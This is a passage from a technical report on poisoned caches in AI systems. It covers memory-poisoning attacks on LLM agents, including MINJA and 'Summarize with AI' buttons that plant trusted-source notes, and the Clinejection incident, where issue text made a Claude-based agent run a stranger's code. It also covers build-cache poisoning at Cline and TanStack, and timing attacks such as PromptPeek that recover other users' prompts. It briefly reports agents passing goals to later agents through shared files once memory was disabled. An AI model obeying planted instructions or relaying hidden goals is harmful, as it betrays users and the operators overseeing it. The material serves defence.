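| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89% | 95% | 80% |

The models differed most in how often they saved these notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved them, but acted on 60% of those it was given. It saved notes about preferences and beliefs more often, at 64%. The full attack succeeded for 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and for at most 5% of unrelated ones.

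Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each site. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in their tests, so the results show that real products are vulnerable too, but not how often a typical attempt would work.

*AgentCanary* (2026) found that many agents trust a retrieved memory without checking it again. DNS resolvers treat their cached records the same way.

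### How the memory's design changes the harm

In *MemoryDojo* (2026), Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues placed one hostile passage in one tool result, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. They repeated this with five open-source memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, and had another model refine the passage for each system.

| Memory system | Stored the passage in some form | Retrieved it in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, refined passage |
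|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Graphiti stores whole sessions but returns short facts about how things are related, which can leave out the hostile text. Mem0 extracts facts before storing anything, so it sometimes did not store the hostile text at all. Neither design filters reliably, but both show that what a memory system keeps and returns can matter as much as the model.

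An agent that follows a planted note may also save a record of what it did, and that record can contain the hostile instruction. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues found such copies in all five systems. Anyone removing the instruction would have to find and delete these copies as well as the original note.

Memories that already held about 50 harmless conversations were harder to poison, because searches could return other notes instead of the planted one. In those tests, the attack affected from 0% of later tasks on Letta to 5% on Memora, but 45% of the Memora runs included at least one affected task.

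### Memories shared between people and agents

If the hospital's payroll team shares one assistant with one memory, an attacker may not need a document. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user only asks questions. The agent writes the harmful records itself and later retrieves them for somebody else. According to *SMSR* (2026), agents stored MINJA's records in about 98% of attempts.

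Some workplace assistants read a whole team's conversation and save facts from it. *MemPoison* (2026) notes that any member, or anyone who takes over a member's account, can influence the assistant's replies to the others. Giving each person a separate memory prevents this, but a hostile document can still poison each person's memory when they open it.

Agents can also pass material to one another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents stored goals for a later agent to pursue, even when the later agent ran on a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory feature, some agents used shared files instead. An operator who protects only the memory feature may therefore miss part of what agents share.

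### Companies that plant recommendations

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (February 2026) reported that ordinary businesses were already trying to write to the memories of people's AI assistants. It examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields that included health, finance and law. Most of the prompts were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to give a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Free software made such buttons easy to add to a website.

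Every case involved a real company promoting itself. Like Kashpureff, who sent InterNIC's visitors to his own page, the companies identified themselves in the notes they planted. But a user who finds such a note months later may mistake it for their own preference. Microsoft also pointed out that some of the sites had comments and forums, so an assistant that trusts the site might also trust strangers who post there.

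Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many memories changed. It said results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours people had reported earlier. It advised users to look through their saved memories and delete any they didn't recognise.

### Notes that lose their source

Planted notes reintroduce the kind of error about origin that DNS defences address. The brochure really does come from the supplier, but once the assistant records that the nurse prefers the supplier's products, it attributes the supplier's words to the nurse. With the filled-in request behind a button, the origin is lost even earlier. The request reaches the assistant as the user's own message, so a filter that separates users' instructions from outside documents may let it through.

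Pulipaka and colleagues tested defences that try to preserve this distinction. One gave the model refined instructions not to save notes in response to requests in outside text. GPT-5.5 then saved 1% of the planted notes about preferences and beliefs, but 15% after the attacker adapted. For Kimi K2.6, the rate rose from 6% to 65%. Another defence marked outside text as untrusted and added simpler instructions. Four of the six models then saved at most 3% of the notes, even under the adapted attack, but DeepSeek V4 Pro saved 56%.

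Both defences rely on the model to keep to the boundary. The software could enforce it instead, by attaching the document's address to any note saved while the assistant was reading it, or by asking the user before saving. That would make the assistant slower to learn. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving notes freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

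## Build and package caches used by automated coding agents

Unlike a poisoned web page or memory, a poisoned build cache can do harm without a model acting on it, because the next job may run the program files it contains.

Suppose the hospital's agent finishes its repair and submits the new script. A build service then starts a job that downloads the packages the script depends on, builds the program and tests it. Each job usually starts on a clean machine, so without a cache it would have to download every package again. An agent that tests every small change starts many jobs, so restoring the packages from a cache saves a lot of time.

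### What the key covers

GitHub, which hosts software projects, runs these jobs through its GitHub Actions service. Jobs in the same project can share a cache. A project usually has a lock file, which lists the exact version of each package it needs. An example in GitHub's *cache action usage* combines the name of the operating system with a SHA-256 hash of the lock file to form the cache key. If someone changes the lock file, the key changes too, and the job looks for an entry under the new key.

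The cache key is derived from the list of packages, not from the saved files, so a job that can save an entry under that key can put any files in it. An attacker therefore doesn't need a hash collision to poison the cache. GitHub warns that cache contents are "not signed or verified". SGLang's keys for adapters had a similar weakness.

GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite an existing cache entry. But when a project's cache exceeds its limit, 10 GB by default, GitHub deletes the entries that have gone unused the longest. An attacker who can save enough data can therefore force out a genuine entry and then save their own under the same key.

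### How a minor job can affect a release

Some automated jobs in public projects process bug reports and proposed changes from strangers. Maintainers can give these jobs few permissions and keep the publishing credentials in a separate release job. But if the jobs share a cache, a job with few permissions can save files that the release job later restores and runs, which gives whoever wrote those files the release job's permissions.

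### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to answer new issues (public bug reports and requests) on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The agent could run commands and change files on the machine it ran on.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, discovered the vulnerability later that month and described it in *Clinejection*. Text in an issue could make the agent run a stranger's code. The maintainers had restricted the agent's GitHub permissions, and the only secret it could access directly was its Claude API key. But the agent's job shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. The stranger's code could put poisoned files in that cache, and the nightly job would later restore them.

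The job that published Cline's main version did not use the cache, but this gave little protection because the nightly job's credentials could also publish the main version. Two extension marketplaces tied credentials to the publisher rather than to a particular product, and Cline used one package for both versions on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach the company, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day, stopped using the cache in its publishing jobs and replaced its credentials. Two days later it told Khan that it had revoked all the old credentials and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. But it had deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one still worked.

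At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. According to Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change was an added installation step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated program. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the bad one at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. StepSecurity, a security company, put the number of downloads at roughly 4,000, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected.

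### What the intruder is known to have done

Khan tested only the first step, in his own copy of Cline's repository, where Claude ran the planted code in every attempt. He inferred the remaining steps from Cline's configuration and from his earlier work using the same cache technique to demonstrate flaws in other projects.

Cline confirmed that the intruder used an npm token that Cline had failed to revoke. How the intruder obtained the token "has not been publicly confirmed", according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. There are signs that the cache was involved. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way typical of a tool that Khan had released to demonstrate cache poisoning. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone claiming to have working Cline credentials.

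This evidence makes the cache a likely route but doesn't establish that the intruder entered through the AI agent. Khan called the agent the most obvious path and said the actual path was unclear. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the intruder "reportedly" did so, which fits the evidence better.

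### The TanStack releases of May 2026

Three months later, an attacker poisoned the build cache of TanStack, which makes widely used open-source components for websites, and used it to publish much more harmful software. According to SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target*, the attacker, an outsider, opened a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code) on 11 May 2026. An automated job ran the proposed code with access to the main project's cache, and the code saved poisoned files there. The attacker then edited the pull request so that it appeared to contain no changes. The poisoned files stayed in the cache, just as a false record stays in a resolver after someone corrects the DNS server.

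A timeline by the security company Strobes shows that the poisoned entry was saved at 11:29 UTC. TanStack's release job restored it almost eight hours later, after maintainers had merged unrelated changes. Between about 19:20 and 19:26, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, according to TanStack's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) reproduces. Installing one let the malware steal passwords and keys, then try to infect other packages the victim maintained.

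Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that TanStack admitted detection could have taken far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests. By the next day, trackers had counted at least 169 affected packages on npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python (Borecraft, 2026). Grafana Labs, an affected software maker, later confirmed in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the intrusion had not gone beyond its GitHub environment.

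The advisory rates the severity 9.6 out of 10 and attributes the attack to three known weaknesses, none of which involves an AI agent. The job that let in the attacker's code was ordinary automation. Attackers can reach the cache without an agent, but an agent that reads public messages gives them another way to do so.

### Who may read and write GitHub's cache

A project's code has a main version, the default branch, and other branches where people prepare changes. GitHub lets a job restore cache entries from its own branch and from the default branch, but not from sibling branches or branches below its own. A poisoned entry on the default branch can therefore reach jobs throughout the project, while one on a side branch normally stays there.

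| What starts the job | Where it can restore from | Where it can save |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the default branch, or a schedule | The default branch | The default branch |
| An ordinary pull request | Its own earlier runs, the branch it would change and the default branch | An area that only re-runs of the same pull request can use |
| An issue, a comment, or a pull request handled in the main project's context | The default branch | The default branch until June 2026; nowhere since |

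TanStack's pull request belonged in the last row of the table because the project used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which runs a job with the main project's privileges even when a stranger starts it. If the same code had run only as an ordinary pull request, its cache entries would have stayed separate from the main project's.

On 26 June 2026, GitHub made the default branch's cache read-only for jobs that people can start without write access to the project. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that jobs started by a comment, or by a pull request handled in the main project's context, could previously write to it. Jobs started by any of seven triggers, including a direct change to the code and a schedule, can still do so. Other jobs can still restore entries, but if they try to save one, they log a warning and continue.

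Opening an issue is not one of the seven triggers, so the new rule would have blocked the cache route Khan described, as well as the one used against TanStack. The rule applies to GitHub's own website and a related hosted service. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* points out that the announcement doesn't mention GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines, so those companies need to check their version.

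Eight days earlier, GitHub (2026) had changed the standard step that fetches a project's code. By default, the step no longer fetches a stranger's unreviewed code in the most common dangerous cases. GitHub also applied the change to earlier releases, and administrators can now restrict who may start jobs and which triggers they may use, according to InfoQ (2026).

These rules do little to keep cached data confidential. GitHub warns that anyone who can open a pull request can read the cache of the branch it targets, so projects shouldn't store passwords or tokens in the cache.

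### Keeping the cache out of release jobs

The most direct fix is for release jobs to restore nothing from a shared cache. Khan recommended this to Cline, arguing that integrity matters more in a release than saving a few minutes of build time. The change adds little build time overall because most projects run tests far more often than they publish. The rule has to cover every job whose credentials allow it to publish to users, including jobs that publish only test versions.

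Some build tools restore a cache automatically, so maintainers may not realise that a release depends on one. In August 2026 the developer of setup-uv, which prepares machines for Python projects, turned off automatic caching for releases and several other sensitive events. A project can still turn it on explicitly (Stillhammer, 2026, *Disable automatic caching for sensitive events*).

A release job without a cache still downloads packages from public registries. If one of those packages is malicious, the job will include it in the release.

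### Read-only access for untrusted jobs

Making the cache read-only for untrusted jobs keeps most of its speed benefit, since these jobs can still use entries that trusted jobs have saved. Like the bailiwick rule, this restriction lets a party play a legitimate part in the system without the authority to write what others will rely on.

GitHub decides whether to trust a job based on the event that started it, not on what the job reads. As trackr.live notes, an attacker who can influence a trusted job can still get around this rule. If a maintainer schedules an AI agent to answer the day's issues each night, GitHub gives it write access to the cache, even though strangers wrote the text it reads. An agent that reads text from strangers should not be able to write to a shared cache, whatever event starts it.

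Maintainers can also limit what the agent can do. Khan advised Cline to let its agent read files and use a few necessary GitHub commands, without general permission to run commands or edit files. Text in an issue might still mislead the agent but could no longer make it run a stranger's program.

### Pinned hashes

A lock file can also record a hash of each package's contents, a practice called pinning. The package manager then refuses to install a download that doesn't match. A project whose lock file named older versions of Cline or TanStack's packages would not have installed the malicious versions until someone updated the file. Runtime Verification, a software security company, recommends both pinning packages and turning off installation scripts, which the malicious releases used in both incidents.

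Pinning cannot show whether a new version is safe. If a programmer updates the lock file while a malicious release is the latest, the file records that release's hash, and every later check passes.

A lock file gives a build cache only limited protection. Cline's nightly job installed its packages from the lock file after restoring the cache, but the recorded hashes cover only packages. GitHub warns that restored cache contents can change other files that the job then runs. To detect such changes, the job would have to compare everything it restores with hashes that no untrusted job could have changed.

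### Short-lived publishing credentials

A token stolen from Cline still worked eight days after the company thought it had revoked its credentials. After the incident, Cline switched to publishing through OpenID Connect (OIDC), in which GitHub identifies the running job to npm, and npm gives that job a temporary credential. This leaves no permanent publishing token for an intruder to steal and use later.

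TanStack used OIDC when it was attacked. The poisoned files ran inside its release job, where the attacker's code took the temporary credential from the machine's memory and used it immediately. InfoQ reports that no npm tokens were stolen. According to Borecraft, the malicious packages carried valid signed statements of where they had been built. Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them, but they don't help when the attacker's code is running in the job that is allowed to publish.

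In May 2026 npm introduced staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor (The Hacker News, *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks*, 2026). Staged publishing would have given TanStack's maintainers a good chance of noticing the 84 versions they had not prepared. A maintainer is less likely to notice when a poisoned cache alters a release they expect, because the release's name and version number would look right.

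## Dividing a cache between users and what it costs

GitHub's read-only rule stops untrusted jobs from writing to a project's cache, but those jobs can still read it. An operator who also needs to keep tenants from reading each other's data has to divide the cache, which loses some of the reuse that made the cache worthwhile.

### Four arrangements

The vendor of the hospital's assistant could set up a cache in any of these ways:

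| Arrangement | Who may receive a poisoned entry | Whose activity a cache hit can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One cache for all | Every tenant | Any tenant's |
| One per organisation | The writer's colleagues | A colleague's |
| One per user | The writer alone | Nobody else's |
| A shared read-only layer with private layers above it | The writer alone, unless the vendor poisons the shared layer | Nobody else's, if the vendor fills the shared layer in advance |

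In the layered arrangement, the software checks the user's private layer and then the shared one. If neither has the result, it stores the new result in the private layer. GitHub does much the same for ordinary pull requests, whose jobs can restore entries from the default branch but save to their own area.

Giving each organisation its own cache still lets colleagues learn about one another. That may be acceptable in a small company, but the hospital's payroll office and its wards have a trust boundary between them.

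### Tenant labels and secret salts

Tenants don't need separate machines if the cache follows Wu, Ying and colleagues' rule that different tenants' cache keys must differ. vLLM accepts an optional salt with each request and adds it to the hash of the prompt's first block, so only requests with the same salt can reuse the cached entry. The hidden seed that vLLM uses against collisions doesn't separate tenants, because all tenants on the server share it.

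Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, derives each tenant's salt from the tenant's identity. In simplified form:

σ = HMAC(K, p)

h₀ = H(σ, b₀)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, bⱼ) for every later block

Here p is the tenant's identity, K is a secret that stays on the server, HMAC is a standard hash that uses a secret key, and bⱼ is the prompt's jth block. Because the cache keys are chained, the salt in the first block changes all of them.

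The server should take p from the user's login. If users could supply their own salts, anyone who learned the hospital's salt could use the hospital's cache. When only the server can set the value, an ordinary tenant number is enough to keep the entries apart.

SGLang's tree of stored text has no hashes to salt, so each tenant would need a separate tree. Salting doesn't divide a semantic cache either, so the software has to search each tenant's entries separately.

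### What a fast reply reveals

A shared cache can leak data even if every entry in it is correct. A user who sends some text and gets an unusually quick reply can infer that someone else sent the same text recently. In DNS, a user can infer a recent lookup by someone else from a record that arrives with part of its TTL already gone. This usually matters little for a public website's address, but it can matter more for a prompt, which may contain a patient's notes.

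A shared cache can make replies start much sooner. Addagada measured 149.6 milliseconds to the first token of the reply without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it, using a 7-billion-parameter model and a shared opening of 2,119 tokens.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for this difference in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared the second account's reply times with those for entirely new prompts, using 250 measurements of each. Using random letters ruled out accidental matches with other customers' prompts.

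Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. OpenAI's affected model computed embeddings, while the OpenAI chat model they tested shared its cache only within an organisation, which matched OpenAI's documentation. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the results.

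The audit by Gu and colleagues showed that an attacker could check whether someone had sent a particular text. The researchers could not recover an unknown prompt word by word because they could not reliably detect one extra matching token. Repeating a measurement didn't help, since the attacker's own request puts the guess in the cache.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts from their own SGLang server using an attack called PromptPeek, described in *I Know What You Asked*. When requests are waiting, SGLang first serves those that share the longest opening with text already in the cache. The attacker sends several guesses at the next token and sees which one the server answers early, so the attack doesn't need precise timing.

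PromptPeek recovered all or part of 95% of prompts when the attacker had no background knowledge, and 99% of users' inputs when the attacker knew the surrounding template. Full recovery was less common. Without background knowledge, the attack recovered 90% of a set of plain instructions in full, but only 31% of prompts from an online marketplace, which contained typos and odd symbols. With one known template, 60 requests were enough to find a user's sex, age, weight and height.

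Those tests ran on a single graphics processor. In a public cloud, the attacker's request may go to a different machine from the victim's, and other users' traffic may push the victim's entry out of memory. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the attack began to recover less once there were more than 200 users.

vLLM makes this kind of guessing harder because it matches whole blocks, normally of 16 tokens. Addagada puts the number of possible blocks at about 10^83. Many business prompts follow a template, though, and the attacker may need to guess only an account number. Checking whether one particular number is in the cache takes a single request, whatever the block size. If the hospital and the insurer shared a cache and the vendor gave both the same form, someone at the insurer could test whether the hospital had recently asked about a given patient.

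A provider could instead delay cached replies until they seem to take as long as uncached ones. It would still save computing time, but its customers would no longer get faster replies. The delays would also have to be long, because uncached replies vary a good deal in how long they take and an attacker can average over many requests.

Web browsers had a similar problem. Gu and colleagues cite research from 2000 on how a site can learn about a person's browsing by timing how quickly the browser loads another site's file. Chrome, Firefox and Safari now include the site the user is visiting in the cache key. Two sites that use the same font or script no longer share a cached copy, so the browser downloads it twice.

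### Isolation rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI does not share prompt caches between organisations or across regional processing boundaries, according to its documentation in November 2026. On some platforms, Anthropic separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation's account (*Prompt caching*). Google Cloud never shares cached data between projects.

| Provider | Who shares a cache | How a customer can divide it further |
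|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation, within a processing region | A separate cache key for each user or client |
| Anthropic, on its own API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry | One workspace | More workspaces |
| Anthropic, on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed Claude | One organisation | Separate organisations |
| Google | One project | More projects |

These boundaries separate the provider's own customers. If the assistant's vendor buys all its model access through one account, they don't separate the hospital from the insurer, and the vendor has to do that itself. OpenAI recommends a separate key for each client partly for this reason, and notes that it helps prevent "cache-hit probing". A vendor that relies on Anthropic's workspaces would lose this separation if it moved the service to Bedrock.

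Gateways, which pass requests from many customers to several providers, raise the same problem. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, asks whether OpenRouter's use of shared credentials could put all its users in one cache, even at providers that give each organisation a separate cache.

OpenAI and Anthropic also report how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache, so that customers can check their bills. If the vendor passed these counts on to the hospital and the insurer without dividing the cache, either could see how much of a prompt was already cached without timing the responses.

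### How much reuse a division loses

A simple model gives the share of requests that a cache can answer. Suppose requests for an item arrive at an average rate λ, and the cache keeps the item for a fixed time T after storing it. The first request is a miss, which stores the item. On average, λT more requests arrive before it expires, and all of them are hits. The next request is a miss and starts the cycle again. Each cycle therefore has one miss and λT hits, so the hit rate is

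h = λT / (1 + λT)

If each tenant asks for an item once every ten lifetimes on average, λT is 0.1 and a private cache hits 9% of the time. If 100 such tenants share a cache, λT is 10 and the hit rate is 91%. The service computes the item ten times as often with private caches as with the shared one.

| λT for each tenant | Hit rate, private cache | Hit rate, cache shared by 100 tenants |
|---|---|---|
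| 0.01 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 91% | 99.9% |

Dividing a cache between tenants reduces its benefit most when many of them each use the same item occasionally. A tenant that uses an item constantly still gets most of the benefit from its own cache.

The model assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that all tenants have the same demand, and that every request reaches a cache with enough memory to keep the item for its full lifetime. Private caches do worst when demand is equal. If one of the 100 tenants sent half of all requests and the others split the rest evenly, private caches would hit 44% of the time overall.

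Anthropic's cache also differs from the model because it restarts an entry's lifetime, five minutes by default, each time someone uses the entry. A request is then a hit if the previous one came less than T earlier, so the hit rate is 1 − e^(−λT). This gives 9.5% for the private cache and more than 99.9% for the shared one. OpenAI keeps cached results on individual machines and may send requests to other machines when traffic is heavy, which lowers the hit rate.

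Low hit rates can also cost money. For most of OpenAI's recent models, writing text to the cache for 30 minutes costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and reading it costs 0.1 times. The average price, relative to no caching, is

1.25(1 − h) + 0.1h

The vendor pays about a fifth of the ordinary price for the cached text at a 91% hit rate, but about 15% more than the ordinary price at a 9% hit rate. Caching saves money only above a hit rate of about 22%, so a vendor that gives each client a separate key might turn caching off for clients who rarely use the assistant.

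### Measured costs and selective sharing

Gu and colleagues recommended a cache for each user, and expected it to keep much of the benefit because different users rarely send prompts with long matching openings. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found that this depends on the work. They measured how much of the cached material could be reused in three collections of prompts:

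| Collection | Reuse within one user's prompts | Reuse between users |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT conversations | 7% | 25% |
| Multi-turn chat | 31% | 9% |
| Prompts for many tasks | 0% | 63% |

Giving each user a separate cache increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a model with 13 billion parameters, and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion. Larger models take longer to process a prompt, so losing a cache hit adds more delay.

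Chu and colleagues built SafeKV to recover some of this time. It marks every new block as private and records who created it. In the background, fixed rules look for items such as phone numbers, a small model checks for less obvious private information, and the main model examines the hardest cases, which make up less than 8% of requests. Other users can reuse a block once it passes. Users never wait for these checks, which affect only how soon sharing begins.

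In conversations on DeepSeek-R1, fully separating users' caches increased the wait for the first token by 118%, compared with 34% for SafeKV. On a large Qwen model, the increases were 50% and 12%. When all users had the same long instructions, sharing only those instructions was slightly faster than SafeKV, and it doesn't require a model to recognise private text.

SafeKV's security depends on that recognition. The small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary test prompts but only about 50% on longer ones where the context mattered. The strongest main models raised this to over 90%. SafeKV therefore also watches how people use each shared block:

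reuse diversity = number of different users / number of hits

Repeated probing by one user lowers this ratio. If it stays low, SafeKV makes the block private again. Overall, attackers failed to distinguish hits from misses in more than 94% of test periods, but a single success may be enough to confirm an account number.

*CacheSolidarity* (2026), by contrast, shares prompt openings between users by default and isolates those with suspicious patterns of reuse. It doesn't examine what the text means, so it avoids the errors of a privacy detector, but a single well-chosen request may not look suspicious.

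Addagada proposes leaving the opening blocks unsalted and adding the salt at the first block that may contain private text, so that all later keys differ between tenants. With 2,000 tokens of shared instructions followed by 119 private ones, the server would process 8 blocks instead of 133. Addagada estimates that this would keep 93% of the benefit of full sharing. With 1,500 shared tokens, the estimate is 63%. vLLM can add the salt only at the first block, so it would need a new setting, and somebody would have to decide where the private text begins. Addagada tested the salting defence only in simulation.

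### Public and private results in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets AI agents connect to outside tools and data. Since its revision of 28 July 2026, it has required servers to state whether six kinds of result are public or private. These include lists of available tools and the contents of documents, but not the results of running a tool.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), any client or shared gateway may store a public result and give it to any user. A cache may reuse a private result only under the same authorisation, so each access token needs its own cache. The server also sets a lifetime for each result, and the protocol proposal behind the change cites DNS TTLs as a precedent.

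The private mark is necessary because the standard cache key contains only the type of request and its parameters. If the hospital and the insurer both ask a server for "staff handbook", their requests have the same key. The gateway keeps the two results apart if they are marked private. The standard also forbids caching a result that depended on further input from the user, since the key doesn't include that input. This rules out one form of the unkeyed inputs that Kettle found in web caches.

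If a server wrongly marks the hospital's handbook as public, a gateway could give it to the insurer, even if the server had checked the hospital's login. Under Model Context Protocol, servers should therefore not rely on the mark for access control. The official Python software reduces the risk of wrong marks by making results private with a lifetime of zero by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*.

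### What tenants can share

Sharing raises the hit rate only for text that more than one tenant sends. The insurer has no ordinary reason to send the hospital's patient notes, so sharing would add hits on them mainly when someone was guessing their contents. Keeping such text private therefore barely lowers the hit rate. The drop in hit rate in the model and the measurements comes mostly from common text, which is usually less sensitive.

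Whether tenants can safely share an entry also depends on who can influence its contents. Which tenant caused the server to store the entry matters in a semantic cache, but not in a prefix cache with a sound key.

| Content | Share between tenants? |
|---|---|
| Prefix results for the vendor's own instructions | Yes, among the vendor's customers |
| Public web pages and packages | Yes, if tenants cannot change the stored copies |
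| Tool lists that are the same for everyone | Yes |
| Finished answers in a semantic cache | Only those that the vendor has written or approved |
| Prefix results for text that users supply | No |
| Internal documents, saved memories and anything derived from them | No |

The vendor's instructions may be a trade secret. In a third set of tests, PromptPeek recovered all or part of 98% of such instruction templates when the attacker knew the user's input and the reply. The vendor can share the cached results of its instructions among customers who use the same assistant, but should not let outsiders send their own prompts to that cache.

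## Checking, expiring and removing cache entries

Dividing a cache limits how many people a false entry can reach. The people who share a division still need a way to check whether entries are true, stop using old ones and remove false ones. All three tasks depend on what the software recorded when it stored the entry.

### What to store with each entry

In an example from *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an attacker puts payment instructions, valid only until 30 June, in a PDF about a new supplier. An assistant reads the PDF on 30 May and saves the instructions without the end date. Because that date is missing, the assistant sends an invoice payment to an obsolete account on 13 July.

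A fuller record, known as provenance, could have prevented this:

| Field | Example | What the agent's software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The PDF, with a fingerprint of its text | Whether this source has a say on this subject |
| Writer | The assistant, while reading an outside document | Whether the user stated the fact or a stranger did |
| Time | Read on 30 May, valid until 30 June | Whether the entry is still current |
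| Request | "Review this document" | Whether the entry answers what the new user is asking |
| Inputs | The PDF and two earlier notes | Whether anyone has withdrawn one of them |

The platform's software should fill in these fields, because a model or a document's author could get them wrong or falsify them. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tested a memory that used an entry's origin to help decide whether to store it. Attacks using planted entries never succeeded when the recorded origins were true, but the success rate rose to 30% when the attacker forged the origins and planted fifteen entries.

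*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) makes a note inherit a web page's untrusted status when an agent saves the page's content in its own words. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise relies on the platform's records rather than the note's wording. Similarly, a summary should expire no later than the first of its inputs to expire.

### Checks by the agent's own software

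A cache's operator could check each entry and mark it as safe, as a validating DNS resolver does, but the reader would then have to trust the operator. Similarly, PyPI, the Python package registry, could have displayed which automated job had published a package. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that users would then have had to trust PyPI to report this honestly. PyPI chose instead to distribute signed statements, called attestations, that users can check themselves.

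The agent's side also has information that the cache lacks about what the agent is about to do. For example, an unconfirmed account number may be acceptable in a draft but not in a payment.

Ordinary software around the model should make this check. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, simulated a back-office assistant over 60 sessions and planted 150 items for each of six models. In one condition, the model saw a label showing each note's source and whether it was trusted. In another, software also stopped untrusted notes from starting an action unless the user confirmed them. The table shows how often the planted items caused a wrong action.

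| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four models, but a vendor can't assume they will work on its next model. The remaining 5% for Llama came from confirmations that the simulated user wrongly approved. The planted texts were simple and were not tailored to the defence, so real attackers might do better.

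Enforcement also reduced the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user when nobody was attacking. That share fell from between 89% and 100% to 86% for every model. The workload had 105 requests and 15 genuine facts from outside documents. Each fact normally required one exchange with the user, after which the software stored it as the user's own. The number of these exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts the agent uses, and hardly at all on how many requests it handles.

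Showing labels without enforcing them made the more cautious models ask the same question repeatedly. When the software merged a user's answer with an untrusted note, the result became untrusted too. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes apart solved this.

Provenance works less well as a penalty in search rankings. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), false statements making up 1.2% of an agent's memory cut its accuracy from 85% to 30%. Ranking untrusted entries lower pushed every entry needed to answer the 120 test questions out of the results, and accuracy fell further, to about 4%.

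### Signatures on packages

Signing is most advanced for packages. Publishers used to manage their own long-lived keys, and PyPI (2024) found many old signatures that neither it nor its users could verify. It now accepts only attestations it can verify on upload. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets a build job sign with its temporary OIDC identity, so maintainers have no keys to manage. Projects that use such an identity to publish to PyPI through its standard GitHub step sign by default. Steindler's *Securing Packages in npm, Homebrew, PyPI, Maven Central, and RubyGems* describes the same change in all five package systems.

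Many packages still have no attestation. *I audited the top 50 npm packages* (2026), one developer's informal count, found attestations for six of npm's 50 most-downloaded packages in April.

An attestation names the source code and the job that built the package. SLSA is a specification for secure builds, and its project's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) points out that a check for the expected builder would have passed TanStack's malicious packages, because they came from TanStack's own release job. SLSA's third level requires that no build can put false entries in a cache that another build uses. The attestations built into npm meet only the second level, which has no such requirement.

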